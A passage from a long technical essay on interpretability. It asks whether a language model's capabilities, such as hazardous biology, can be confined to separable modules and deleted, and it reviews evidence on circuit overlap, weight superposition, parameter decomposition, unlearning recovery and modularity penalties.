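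So most of the overlap between whole components isn't reuse of the same neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different ones, or different features that superposition has packed into the same ones. Counting shared blocks therefore doesn't distinguish shared features from superposition. The neuron comparison also leaves out most of what the model used on a given input, because the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for any one example.

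Overlap figures also need a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that any two of its text-grading tasks share about half or more of their components in Gemma-3-12B. Even for variants of the same task, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds average overlaps between circuits of only 0.30 to 0.66. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study counted connections, which overlap less readily than components.

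The best evidence for separate domains comes from *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), which compared circuits for arithmetic with circuits for grammar and word meaning in five models. A circuit for sums written in digits worked well for sums written in words, but arithmetic circuits mostly failed on language tasks, as did language circuits on arithmetic. The circuits for finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" and for finding the main word of a phrase couldn't replace each other, even though both tasks require parsing. Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't establish independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

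Their method can also miss shared features. It scores a connection by how much the activations change between a correct prompt and a slightly altered one, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Features that are equally active in both prompts, such as those for English or furniture, score zero and never enter the circuit. Li and Subramani's circuits also come from pairs of this kind. These studies can show that two tasks have different decisive steps, but they provide little evidence about how much those steps rely on the same background features.

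### Four places for a shared feature

Suppose domains A and B use 100 features each and share 40 of them, for a total of 160 distinct features. Suppose also that each feature has its own dimension, so there is no superposition. The 40 shared features can go in A's module, in B's module, in both, or in a common core that is never deleted.

| Place of the 40 features | Width used | Deleted with A | B's features lost | A's features still in the network |
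|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's module | 160 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| B's module | 160 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Both modules | 200 | 100 | 0 | 40 (B's copies) |
| Common core | 160 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Deleting A's module removes A most thoroughly when the module includes the shared features, but it also breaks two-fifths of B. Putting those features in B's module instead protects B but leaves two-fifths of A intact.

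Giving each domain its own copy of the 40 shared features takes 25% more width and some way to stop training from merging the copies. Deleting A's module then removes everything in it and B still works, but B's copies of the 40 features remain. The network therefore loses the same 60 features it would lose if the two domains used a common core. The ablation may look cleaner at first, because nothing connects B's copies to A's outputs, but retraining can rebuild those connections. As long as B has to keep working, the network must keep the 40 features somewhere.

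The common core is therefore the natural choice. If the only planned deletion is A, it does no better than putting the common features in B's module, but it also lets someone delete B later without harming A. Its advantage over separate copies grows with the number of domains. With ten domains that each have 60 features of their own and share the same 40, a core uses 640 dimensions and separate copies use 1,000.

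Biology and chemistry share features that history doesn't use. If these features sit in the core, deleting both biology and chemistry leaves them behind. An exact solution would need a separate block for every group of domains that has features in common, which means up to four blocks for three domains and 1,013 for ten. A designer would have to use a few broad blocks and accept that some features end up in the wrong one.

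Ordinary training already produces something like a shared core. Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into the components both used and the components only one used. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. They suggest that models may generalise this way, by applying the same general operations to new situations. If sharing also increases with scale, as the comparison between languages suggests, a larger model's core would hold a larger fraction of each domain, and deleting a module would remove less of its domain.

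### General biology and hazardous biology

In the worked count, 60 of A's 100 features belong to A alone. A dangerous capability could have far fewer features of its own. Suppose hazardous biology uses 100 features and general biology also uses 90 of them. Deleting all 100 would break general biology, while deleting only the ten unshared features would leave the model with 90 of the 100 features that hazardous biology uses.

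Cloud and colleagues use this overlap to argue against filtering the training data. A model that never sees a text about weapons might still learn enough from ordinary biology to be dangerous, and a filter broad enough to prevent that would make the model useless for biology. They propose instead to confine a more limited set of capabilities to a known part of the network and then delete that part. They concede that some harm may be unavoidable, so they claim only that this plausibly gives a better tradeoff between what the model loses and what it keeps.

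A capability that needs all 100 of its features stops working if it loses ten of them. Deleting only the ten that general biology doesn't use would therefore disable the capability and leave general biology intact. This works only if the ten are necessary and hard to recover from the 90 that remain.

The second condition is doubtful, because a network that knows most of a subject may learn the rest quickly, as a student does. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model so that learning from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", went into chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. After a little retraining on general text and two hazardous documents, the increases were 0.18 on the hazardous texts and 0.03 on general text, so about nine-tenths of the damage to the hazardous texts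 had been undone. The deleted neurons may have held mostly shared features, which the model rebuilt, and a small remainder that stayed lost. But deleting any busy neurons might cause a large temporary disruption, so the size of the first increase doesn't measure sharing precisely.

Retraining a network on related abilities can bring back a forgotten one, even without examples of the forgotten ability itself. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, show this in image classifiers that sort pictures into broad classes. They made a classifier forget one subclass, such as one kind of tree, while keeping its performance on unrelated images steady. Accuracy on the other subclasses of the same broad class typically fell as well. They then trained the classifier to recover on these related images, using updates designed to leave the average loss on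 the forgotten images unchanged. The average loss stayed the same, but accuracy on the forgotten images climbed steadily. Some of those images had become easy for the classifier again, while others had become much harder, which balanced the average.

Cheng and colleagues largely prevented this by also penalising changes in how the loss was spread across the forgotten images. Their method keeps the classifier from giving the right answers for those images, which is a weaker result than removing the features it would use to reach those answers. The features have presumably stayed, since the related images need them.

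Closely linked knowledge can also be easier to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) measured how closely facts about Harry Potter and about US senators were linked by counting how often the people and things involved appeared together in texts. Before removal, four language models recalled closely linked facts more often. After the use of a removal method that directly raises the loss on the unwanted facts, the models were least likely to recall the closely linked ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to shared weights, which the method changes repeatedly. The correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.25), and appearing together in a text is only a rough proxy for sharing features. But if this explanation is right, applying such a method to hazardous biology would concentrate the damage on features that general biology also needs.

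### Features or their combination

The count of 90 and ten assumes that a capability is a set of features, so that removing some of them weakens it. But hazardous biology may have no features of its own. Growing cells, keeping a sample stable and understanding how a virus enters a cell are all ordinary parts of medicine, and the danger may lie entirely in combining them for a particular purpose. A's module in the table would then be empty, and deleting it would have no effect.

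Some of the circuit results fit this view. GPT-2 Medium used nearly the same attention heads for names and for colours, and the two circuits differed in a few heads that directed the others. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the model already had the parts it needed but was using them badly. Kisako and colleagues similarly found that a model used different circuits for the same expression, such as "2 * 1 + 3", depending on whether it had to calculate the answer or write the expression out in words.

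A network still has to compute combinations of features, and a combination it computes regularly may become a feature itself. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron, and a combination that often helps predict the next word could meet that definition. Such a feature would belong to only one domain, so a module could hold it and a deletion could remove it. Addition in Li and Subramani's study may be an example. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components did at least as much damage to the rest as to the task itself. Some capabilities therefore have separate components worth deleting and others apparently don't, and finding out which kind hazardous biology is would require examining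 the network.

Even when a combination has its own feature, deleting that feature leaves the combination's components in the core. The model could then relearn the feature from a few examples, or a user could describe the combination in the prompt and have the model carry out each step with general knowledge. Deletion protects against that user only to the extent that they don't already know what was deleted.

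## Can whole circuits overlap in the same weights?

If the danger in hazardous biology lies in how a model combines ordinary features, removing that danger means removing a computation from the network's weights. Elhage and colleagues' toy model stored features and read them back. A real layer also has to calculate new features from old ones, and several calculations can use the same weights, much as several features can share the same dimensions. Researchers call this weight superposition. A network that computes this way could have a separate circuit for each task but no neuron used by only one circuit.

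### Fitting many small networks into a large one

*Rotations in superposition* uses hand-coded weights to test a construction that packs many circuits into the same weights. Each circuit is a small network with $d$ neurons per layer, and the aim is to fit $T$ of them into one network with $D$ neurons per layer. If $Td$ is no larger than $D$, each circuit can have its own neurons. The construction is for the case where $Td$ is much larger than $D$, and it requires that no input uses more than $z$ circuits.

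For each circuit $t$, the designer chooses two matrices. $E_t$ copies each of the circuit's neurons onto several neurons of the large network, and $U_t$ recovers the circuit's activations by averaging those copies. If $w_t$ stands for the circuit's own weights, the weights between two layers of the large network are

$$W = \sum_t E_t\, w_t\, U_t$$

In each term, from right to left, $U_t$ collects the circuit's activations from the layer below, $w_t$ does the circuit's calculation, and $E_t$ writes the result into the layer above. Each weight in $W$ is therefore a sum of contributions from many circuits.

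To limit the overlap, the designer assigns the $d$ neurons of each circuit to separate groups of network neurons and lets two circuits share at most one neuron within a group. If every circuit neuron has $S$ copies, a neighbouring circuit's signal leaks in at no more than $1/S$ of its strength. The designer also reshuffles the circuits at each layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing one another. The circuits must tolerate some noise, and in particular an unused circuit must stay at zero even when its input is slightly off.

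### Where the errors come from

An active circuit writes its results onto neurons that other circuits also read. This overlap error is typically about $\sqrt{zd/D}$ times the size of the signal, or 9% for $D = 4{,}096$, $d = 8$ and $z = 4$. It is the only error that matters in the first layer.

A larger error appears in the second layer, and it comes from the circuits that are not in use. Their activations should be zero, but the overlap error has given each of them a small false reading. Their weights are still in $W$, because weights stay in place when a circuit is idle. Each idle circuit therefore processes its false reading and writes the result into the next layer, where part of it lands on the neurons of active circuits. One such leak is tiny, but there are nearly $T$ of them. Each contributes a squared error of about $d/D$ times the $zd/D$ it received, so together they produce a typical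 error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

The ReLU keeps this error from growing much faster. A network neuron that only idle circuits use stays at zero as long as the noise is small, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit has switched on. As a result, the error in the active circuits grows only as the square root of the number of layers after the first, instead of by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at every layer. Noise can also wrongly switch a ReLU on or off, but this adds no error beyond what is already counted.

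A network with a single layer of computation never has the larger error, because its inputs can be placed exactly where each circuit needs them. Experiments on one-layer toy networks therefore leave out the hardest part of the problem.

### How many circuits fit

If the error has to stay below the signal for every circuit on every input, the number of circuits is limited to roughly

$$T \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

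ignoring constants and logarithms. The part $D^2/d^2$ is easy to interpret. A layer has $D^2$ weights and a circuit needs $d^2$, so this is the number of circuits whose weights would fit if nothing were wasted. *Block structured computation in superposition* reaches that number with no error at all, in a slightly wider network with two extra layers, for the special case in which exactly one circuit is active. The factor $z^2$ is the price of using several circuits at once.

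In the example with $D = 4{,}096$, $d = 8$ and $z = 4$, the network has room for 512 circuits if each has its own neurons, and the formula allows about 16,000 in superposition. If the network only had to store the circuits' activations, without computing anything from them, the estimate would be $e^{D/8zd}/d$, or about 1.1 million. Doubling the width would double the number of circuits with their own neurons, quadruple the number in superposition, and multiply the storage estimate by almost nine million.

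Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that supports the same conclusion. It concerns pairwise ANDs, outputs that are on only when two given features are both on. A network of width $m$, with fixed depth and precision, whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of these outputs can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ of them, although a layer of that width could store exponentially many. The limit applies to networks flexible enough for every list, and a smaller network may be enough for one particular list.

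The figure of 16,000 is optimistic, since putting the logarithm back lowers it to about 2,100. According to a reply about the hand-coded tests in the discussion under *Rotations in superposition*, the construction works while $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. In the example, that allows about 1,050 circuits, only twice as many as dedicated neurons would. By this threshold, superposition gains nothing until the network is 250 times as wide as a circuit, and the reply also acknowledges that networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition. The gain grows with width, and in a network eight times as wide as the example, the threshold allows 16 times as many circuits as dedicated neurons would.

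### Modular in function but not in neurons

The construction is meant to show what fits, so its implications for separable modules are an inference from the mathematics. In the optimistic case of 16,000 circuits, each circuit neuron can have at most four copies without circuits sharing more neurons than the rule allows. One circuit then uses 32 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and each of those neurons also serves more than a hundred other circuits. Deleting the 32 neurons would remove the circuit, but it would also remove one of the four copies that each of about 500 other circuits relies on.

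The designer can avoid this damage by subtracting $E_t w_t U_t$ from $W$ in every layer, which is possible because $W$ is a sum. This removes the circuit, leaves every other term unchanged, and slightly reduces the noise in the remaining circuits. So the network is modular in function, with distinct circuits that can be removed one at a time, but no circuit has its own group of neurons or weights. Dividing the layer into unconnected blocks would make the circuits easy to find, but would remove many of the weights that store them.

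Subtraction still harms both domains if they share the circuit. It also requires knowing the terms of the sum. The designer knows them, but training produces only $W$, and a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways.

### Why the weights are hard to read

One way to look for the terms is to calculate how strongly each feature drives each feature in a later layer. This number, called a virtual weight, comes from multiplying all the matrices on the path between the two features, so it isn't stored in any single weight of the network. When feature directions overlap, two unrelated features can have a large virtual weight between them. These interference weights either don't affect the network's performance or make it worse, and Olah and colleagues suspect that they are the main obstacle to reading the circuits of a whole model.

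Olah and colleagues showed interference weights in a network that had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained it twice from different random starts. The weights connecting each feature to its own output were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights of the two networks were unrelated. In this simple case, large weights were usually real. The researchers then trained a network to compute random mixtures of 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones no longer separated the two.

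Real weights and interference weights can overlap in size. A real weight may be small because the connection is only slightly useful, and training can leave large interference weights between features that rarely matter on the same input.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example of interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. After the fragment "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight on the direct path from input to output favours the ending "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes any prediction it affects worse. The model still completes the word correctly because its other paths outweigh the error.

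They expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights and measured the effect of removing some of them. Helpful and harmful weights turned up at every size. Effectiveness, an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's output, was a better guide than size. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3 nats. The most effective weights were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were still mixed in the middle range.

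Someone who tried to remove a biology circuit from a model by cutting its largest connections would therefore cut some that do nothing and miss some that matter. Even a perfect list of the connections that matter wouldn't be enough, because removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any change in the model's actual weights.

### Searching for the terms directly

Parameter decomposition looks for the terms in the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) train a set of components that add up to the network's weights. The training aims to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few components as possible on each input. They expect that a fact such as "the sky is blue" could be a single component, even if it involves neurons in several layers, and that removing this component would change nothing on inputs that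 don't use the fact.

This worked fairly well on toy networks with known answers. In a network that stored 40 features in ten dimensions, each feature got a component with almost exactly the right direction, although the components were about 6% too short. Braun and colleagues also decomposed a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 functions. Removing half of the components at a time hardly changed the output unless the component for the active input was among those removed, in which case the error rose sharply. Some components, however, also helped compute a second function.

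*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three reasons why the method was impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and the method estimates the components' importance from gradients, which are often misleading. The paper's replacement method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Small auxiliary networks predict which pieces an input needs. Training then shrinks the other pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output.

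*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version shrinks the unneeded pieces at random and also searches for the most harmful combination of changes. It split the model into about 10,000 active pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many pieces had a recognisable function. Subtracting two of them from the original weights lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. This is the kind of removal the construction requires, though the result comes from a single prompt.

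The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the pieces the method marked as needed, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for harmful ways to shrink the supposedly unneeded pieces. After 20 steps of search, the shrinking changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 320 steps it changed them by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because such a search can exploit harmless interference, but they expect much more robustness is achievable.

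Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how precise an edit can be. They rewrote one piece so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples did the same with less disturbance elsewhere. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. The task favoured the hand edit, because they chose it after finding a few pieces that seemed to handle only emoticons, but the edit used the first technique they tried.

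Decomposition can also go wrong by merging circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share neurons so that each group's sum is a rank-one matrix. A method that looks only for few, simple pieces can leave the eight merged, so they added a penalty on pieces that many inputs need. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) instead narrows the possible decompositions by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. The paper applies this method to Qwen-3-8B and reports that editing the pieces has causal effects.

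### When a shared weight is not a sum

All these methods assume that a shared weight is a sum of contributions. Olah and colleagues made the same assumption at first but have since come to doubt it. Suppose a layer has to double two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles them both. If each feature had its own copy of the circuit, each copy would also have a weight of 2, and adding them would give 4, but the shared weight is only 2. They suggest that sharing may sometimes be closer to taking the larger of two weights than to adding them.

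No edit to such a weight can remove the doubling of just one feature. Subtracting 2 stops both doublings, and subtracting 1 weakens both. The weight could be called a single component that serves two features. It would then be a shared circuit, and deleting it would have the same consequences as deleting a shared feature. Olah and colleagues accept that this view may be reasonable here, but find it less natural when features only partly overlap, because the circuits then share only part of their weights.

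### Whether trained networks do this

A construction shows which weights would work, but gradient descent may never find them. The main test case has been a network from Braun and colleagues with 50 neurons and 100 functions to compute. Each function is a ReLU applied to one of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. The network reached a lower loss than it would have by giving 50 functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and left open whether it was the same as computation in superposition.

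Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the design. The inputs passed through a fixed set of random directions that were not quite at right angles, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. Training the network was therefore equivalent to training it to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ describes the leak. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the leak also returned to the ordinary loss as soon as they continued training it without the leak. The network had apparently learned to fit the leak, although they couldn't fully explain how.

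Changing the loss function produced the missing behaviour. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leak and trained the same kind of network twice. The network trained with the usual squared error computed half of the functions and ignored the others. The network trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, computed all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half. It used five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. When they moved the activations caused by one input onto the neurons belonging to another, the network's strongest output was always the second function.

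So training can find such solutions, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models aren't trained on either loss, and it isn't clear which result applies better to them. The network also has only one layer of computation, so it doesn't have the error that idle circuits cause from the second layer on.

Training another one-layer network produced a different solution, which is harder to split into modules. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron ended up contributing to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. This solution may not survive in a deeper network. A neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through, which suggests that each circuit in superposition must use only a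 small share of the neurons to keep noise from building up across layers.

In language models the evidence is indirect. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the virtual weights in their tiny model account for 90% of the total benefit. That is still roughly eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters, which is expected if each parameter contributes to several connections. But the researchers suspect that a better choice of features would need fewer weights. For example, if many tokens behave alike because they are the same part of speech, one connection could replace thousands.

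It also isn't enough to show that a function can be read from a model's activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a suitable layer with random weights already makes the AND of any two features readable, even though nothing uses the result.

Finding a mechanism that only a network with noisy circuits needs would be stronger evidence. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report evidence of such correction from perturbing the models. Circuits in superposition would need error correction of some kind to keep noise from spreading between layers. But a network that only stored features in superposition would also benefit from it, so the finding is consistent with weight superposition but doesn't establish it.

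## Do penalties on connections between modules reduce superposition or move it?

One way to stop circuits from sharing weights is to remove the weights they would share. A designer can divide each layer into blocks of neurons before training and penalise every weight that connects two different blocks. If training drives those weights close to zero, the network has clear boundaries between blocks, and each block could become a module.

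The weight matrices can confirm that the connections between modules have shrunk, but it is harder to find out what happened to the features that relied on those connections. The reason for packing features together remains, and training will still pack them together wherever the penalty allows it.

### Where superposition can go

If a penalty removes nearly all the weight between four blocks, features whose directions used to spread across all four can end up overlapping inside a single block. This does no harm if every feature in the block comes from the same domain. But the penalty doesn't depend on subject matter, so training may still fill every block with a mixture of domains, which remains the most efficient way to pack features.

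Features can also overlap in parts of the network that the penalty doesn't cover. If only a transformer's neurons are divided into blocks, an attention layer can read a feature from one block's part of the residual stream and write it into another's.

Superposition can also move into small activations, where it is harder to see. A neuron that responds strongly to one feature can respond weakly to many others, so someone who looks only at its strongest responses will conclude that it has a single meaning. Finally, the network may drop the features that no longer fit, which makes its predictions worse.

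Each outcome needs its own measurement:

| Where the features go | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Into overlaps inside a block | The block has more features than neurons, and ablating it damages several domains |
| Into layers without a penalty | Changing the activations of one block changes the other blocks in later layers |
| Into small activations | A neuron's weak responses have different meanings from its strong ones |
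| Nowhere | The loss is higher than in an ordinary network of the same size, probably most of all on rare subjects |

A wider network can avoid all four by giving more features their own neurons, which does reduce superposition. Clean neurons and an unchanged loss are therefore good evidence of a reduction only if the network is also larger than the one it is compared with. If the two networks have the same size and loss, the features have probably moved elsewhere.

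### What blocks cost in capacity

Boundaries take away a great deal of room. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate the loss with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about squeezing points into fewer dimensions without changing the distances between them very much. It guarantees that $n$ dimensions have room for about

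$$e^{\epsilon^2 n/8}$$

directions that are nearly at right angles. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest relative error allowed in the squared distances.

At a tolerance of 0.3, a layer of 4,096 dimensions has room for about $10^{20}$ directions. A block of 1,024 dimensions has room for about 100,000, so four blocks hold about 400,000 total. These figures are only illustrative. Golechha and colleagues leave out the constants and conclude that the number of directions falls exponentially.

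The drop looks much less severe when the number of features is fixed. By the same formula, the undivided layer can hold a million features at a tolerance of 0.16, while four blocks holding 250,000 each need a tolerance of 0.31. Dividing the layer therefore doesn't require dropping any of the million features, but it roughly doubles the error that must be tolerated.

The loss of computational capacity is smaller. The estimated number of circuits that fit in a layer grows with the square of the layer's width, so a block a quarter as wide holds a sixteenth as many, and four blocks together hold a quarter as many. In the earlier example with 4,096 neurons, the optimistic estimate falls from about 16,000 circuits to about 4,000. This arithmetic is not in the paper by Golechha and colleagues, and it assumes that all the circuits active on an input lie in one block, as they would if each block served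 one domain. The number of weights also falls by a factor of four, since dividing a matrix into four separate blocks leaves a quarter of its entries.

Both figures still allow superposition inside a block. A block of 1,024 dimensions with room for 100,000 directions can hold about 100 features per dimension. It also has room for about 1,000 circuits of the size in the example, though only 128 could have their own neurons. Both calculations estimate capacity, and training determines how much of it the network uses.

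### Training with a clusterability loss

To see how much connection there is between blocks, Golechha and colleagues use a score called clusterability, the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies inside blocks:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \,\mathbb{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same block}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when input neuron $i$ and output neuron $j$ belong to the same block and 0 otherwise. With $k$ equal blocks chosen at random, $C$ is about $1/k$. A matrix with no weight between blocks has $C = 1$.

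They first looked for blocks that ordinary training had already produced, using an algorithm that clusters neurons by the strength of their connections or by whether their weights change together during training. On a small image classifier, the best split into two blocks scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce clear boundaries between blocks.

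They then trained networks to have boundaries. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_{u} C_u$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual prediction error, $C_u$ is the clusterability of matrix $u$, and $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability counts. The designer doesn't have to find good blocks beforehand. Starting from the clustering algorithm's blocks gave no lasting advantage, so Golechha and colleagues simply cut each layer into equal runs of adjacent neurons.

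This removes connections very effectively. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m, a small open language model, had the following scores.

| Number of blocks | Random split | Before training with the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.97 makes the blocks look more separate than they are. With four blocks, three-quarters of the matrix entries connect different blocks, and these entries account for 3.4% of the squared weight. A typical weight between blocks is therefore about a ninth as large as one inside a block. If the inputs are independent and about equally strong, the signal a neuron receives from the other three blocks is nearly a fifth as strong as the signal from its own.

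Golechha and colleagues report no loss of performance on the models and tasks they tried. In the simplest case, a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, every component reached complete clusterability and the model still solved the task. Its embeddings resembled those of an ordinary network trained on the same problem, which indicates that both used the same algorithm. The task has only one domain, so it can't test whether blocks can keep domains apart.

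### Smaller circuits in an image classifier

The strongest result concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and deer. Golechha and colleagues trained one classifier with a penalty on connections between its four blocks and one without the penalty. For each class, they repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute, leaving a circuit, and measured what share of the network it made up. On average, the circuits in the classifier without the penalty had 61% more parameters than those in the classifier with it.

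Circuit size doesn't measure superposition. Smaller circuits suggest that each class relies on fewer weights, which should make the classes easier to separate, but a small circuit can still consist entirely of polysemantic neurons. Checking for this would require counting the features in each block. Golechha and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. They expect modular networks to make the search for these directions much easier, but leave the experiment to future work.

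The penalty also left most of the classifier's weights unconstrained. The matrix with blocks connects two layers of 64 neurons and contains less than 2% of the network's weights. About 98% are in the matrix before it, which connects the image to the first of those layers. Every neuron in that layer can receive input from the whole image, so each block can receive any mixture of features. The last matrix, which turns neuron activations into class scores, can also combine neurons from all four blocks.

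Layers without the penalty give the network another way around it. Suppose two neurons each have a single input weight of 1. One reads from its own block and the other reads from a different block, so the clusterability is 0.5. Dividing the second neuron's input weight by ten and multiplying its output weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, because the neuron is a ReLU without a bias, but raises the clusterability to $1/(1 + 0.01)$, or 0.99. The connection between the blocks has moved into an unpenalized output matrix. The classifier's design allows this rescaling, and the clusterability score couldn't detect it.

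A score of this kind would matter less if the blocks did visibly different jobs. The second version of the paper claimed that they did, but the third version withdrew the claim. The evidence in the second version was that the classifier still recognised certain classes well with only one block switched on, and that one block appeared both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer. A 2024 workshop abstract on the same project, Golechha, Cope and Schoots's *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, had also described the circuits as different and disjoint. Some blocks may look specialised in any network, so a claim of specialisation needs a comparison with blocks of the same size in a network without the penalty.

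### Interchangeable blocks in GPT-2

For language models, the evidence for modules comes largely from a test that switches off parts of the network. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with MLP neurons divided into four blocks. On the test examples that the model got right, they switched off three of the four blocks and checked whether the remaining one could still get the example right. They repeated this for every block and counted the results for each example.

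According to the step-by-step calculation in the appendix, the count is the number of blocks that fail when left on alone. A count of one means that the other three blocks each gave the right answer without help. The main text instead treats the count as the number of blocks an example needs. On that reading, most examples need one or two blocks in the modular model, while many need three or four in the ordinary one.

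By that definition, all four blocks failed alone on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model and on about 1% in the modular model. The penalty made the blocks more interchangeable. Clean removal requires the opposite, because deleting any one block would usually leave others that can do the same job. The result may be partly due to easy examples, which attention and the residual stream could answer with very little help from the MLP neurons.

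One explanation is that, in the language models, the penalty applies only to the matrices that carry signals into and out of the MLP neurons. The embeddings and attention layers can still mix the blocks. They can write the same feature into all four parts of the residual stream, so each block can get its own copy of any feature it needs. These copies would make the blocks self-sufficient without giving each its own domain.

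Golechha and colleagues also found that GPT-2's input matrices could usually reach a higher clusterability than its output matrices before performance suffered. They repeated the switching test on chemistry questions with a four-block version of Gemma, a family of open models from Google. But no term in the loss refers to subject matter, so it is unclear why blocks would specialise in chemistry.

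The clusterability loss therefore reduces connections, and in the image classifier it also reduces the size of circuits, but there is no direct evidence that it reduces superposition. Because the loss is unchanged, the network has no extra width, and paths around every penalised matrix remain open, most of the superposition more likely persists inside the blocks and in the free layers.

### Hidden features in small activations

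An older experiment at Anthropic did look for the missing features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each neuron to have one clear meaning. They replaced the activation function of a transformer's MLP neurons with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total, so neurons in a layer compete. When each activation is multiplied by its share, (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This suppresses features spread over many neurons but lets through a feature that has its own neuron.

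With this change alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, as one would expect if the network had been forced to drop features. Adding a normalisation step that rescales the whole vector to a standard size after the activation function restored performance almost completely. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

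The neurons still looked clearer in blind tests, where the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron and judged whether a single idea explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. About 60% of neurons passed in the models with the new function, compared with 35% in ordinary models. For the largest model, the difference was smaller, at 42% compared with 33%.

If a feature is spread over many neurons, the activation function shrinks it, but the normalisation step enlarges it again before the next layer reads it. To look for such features, one researcher sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the weaker responses were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but he considered the difference too large for bias to explain.

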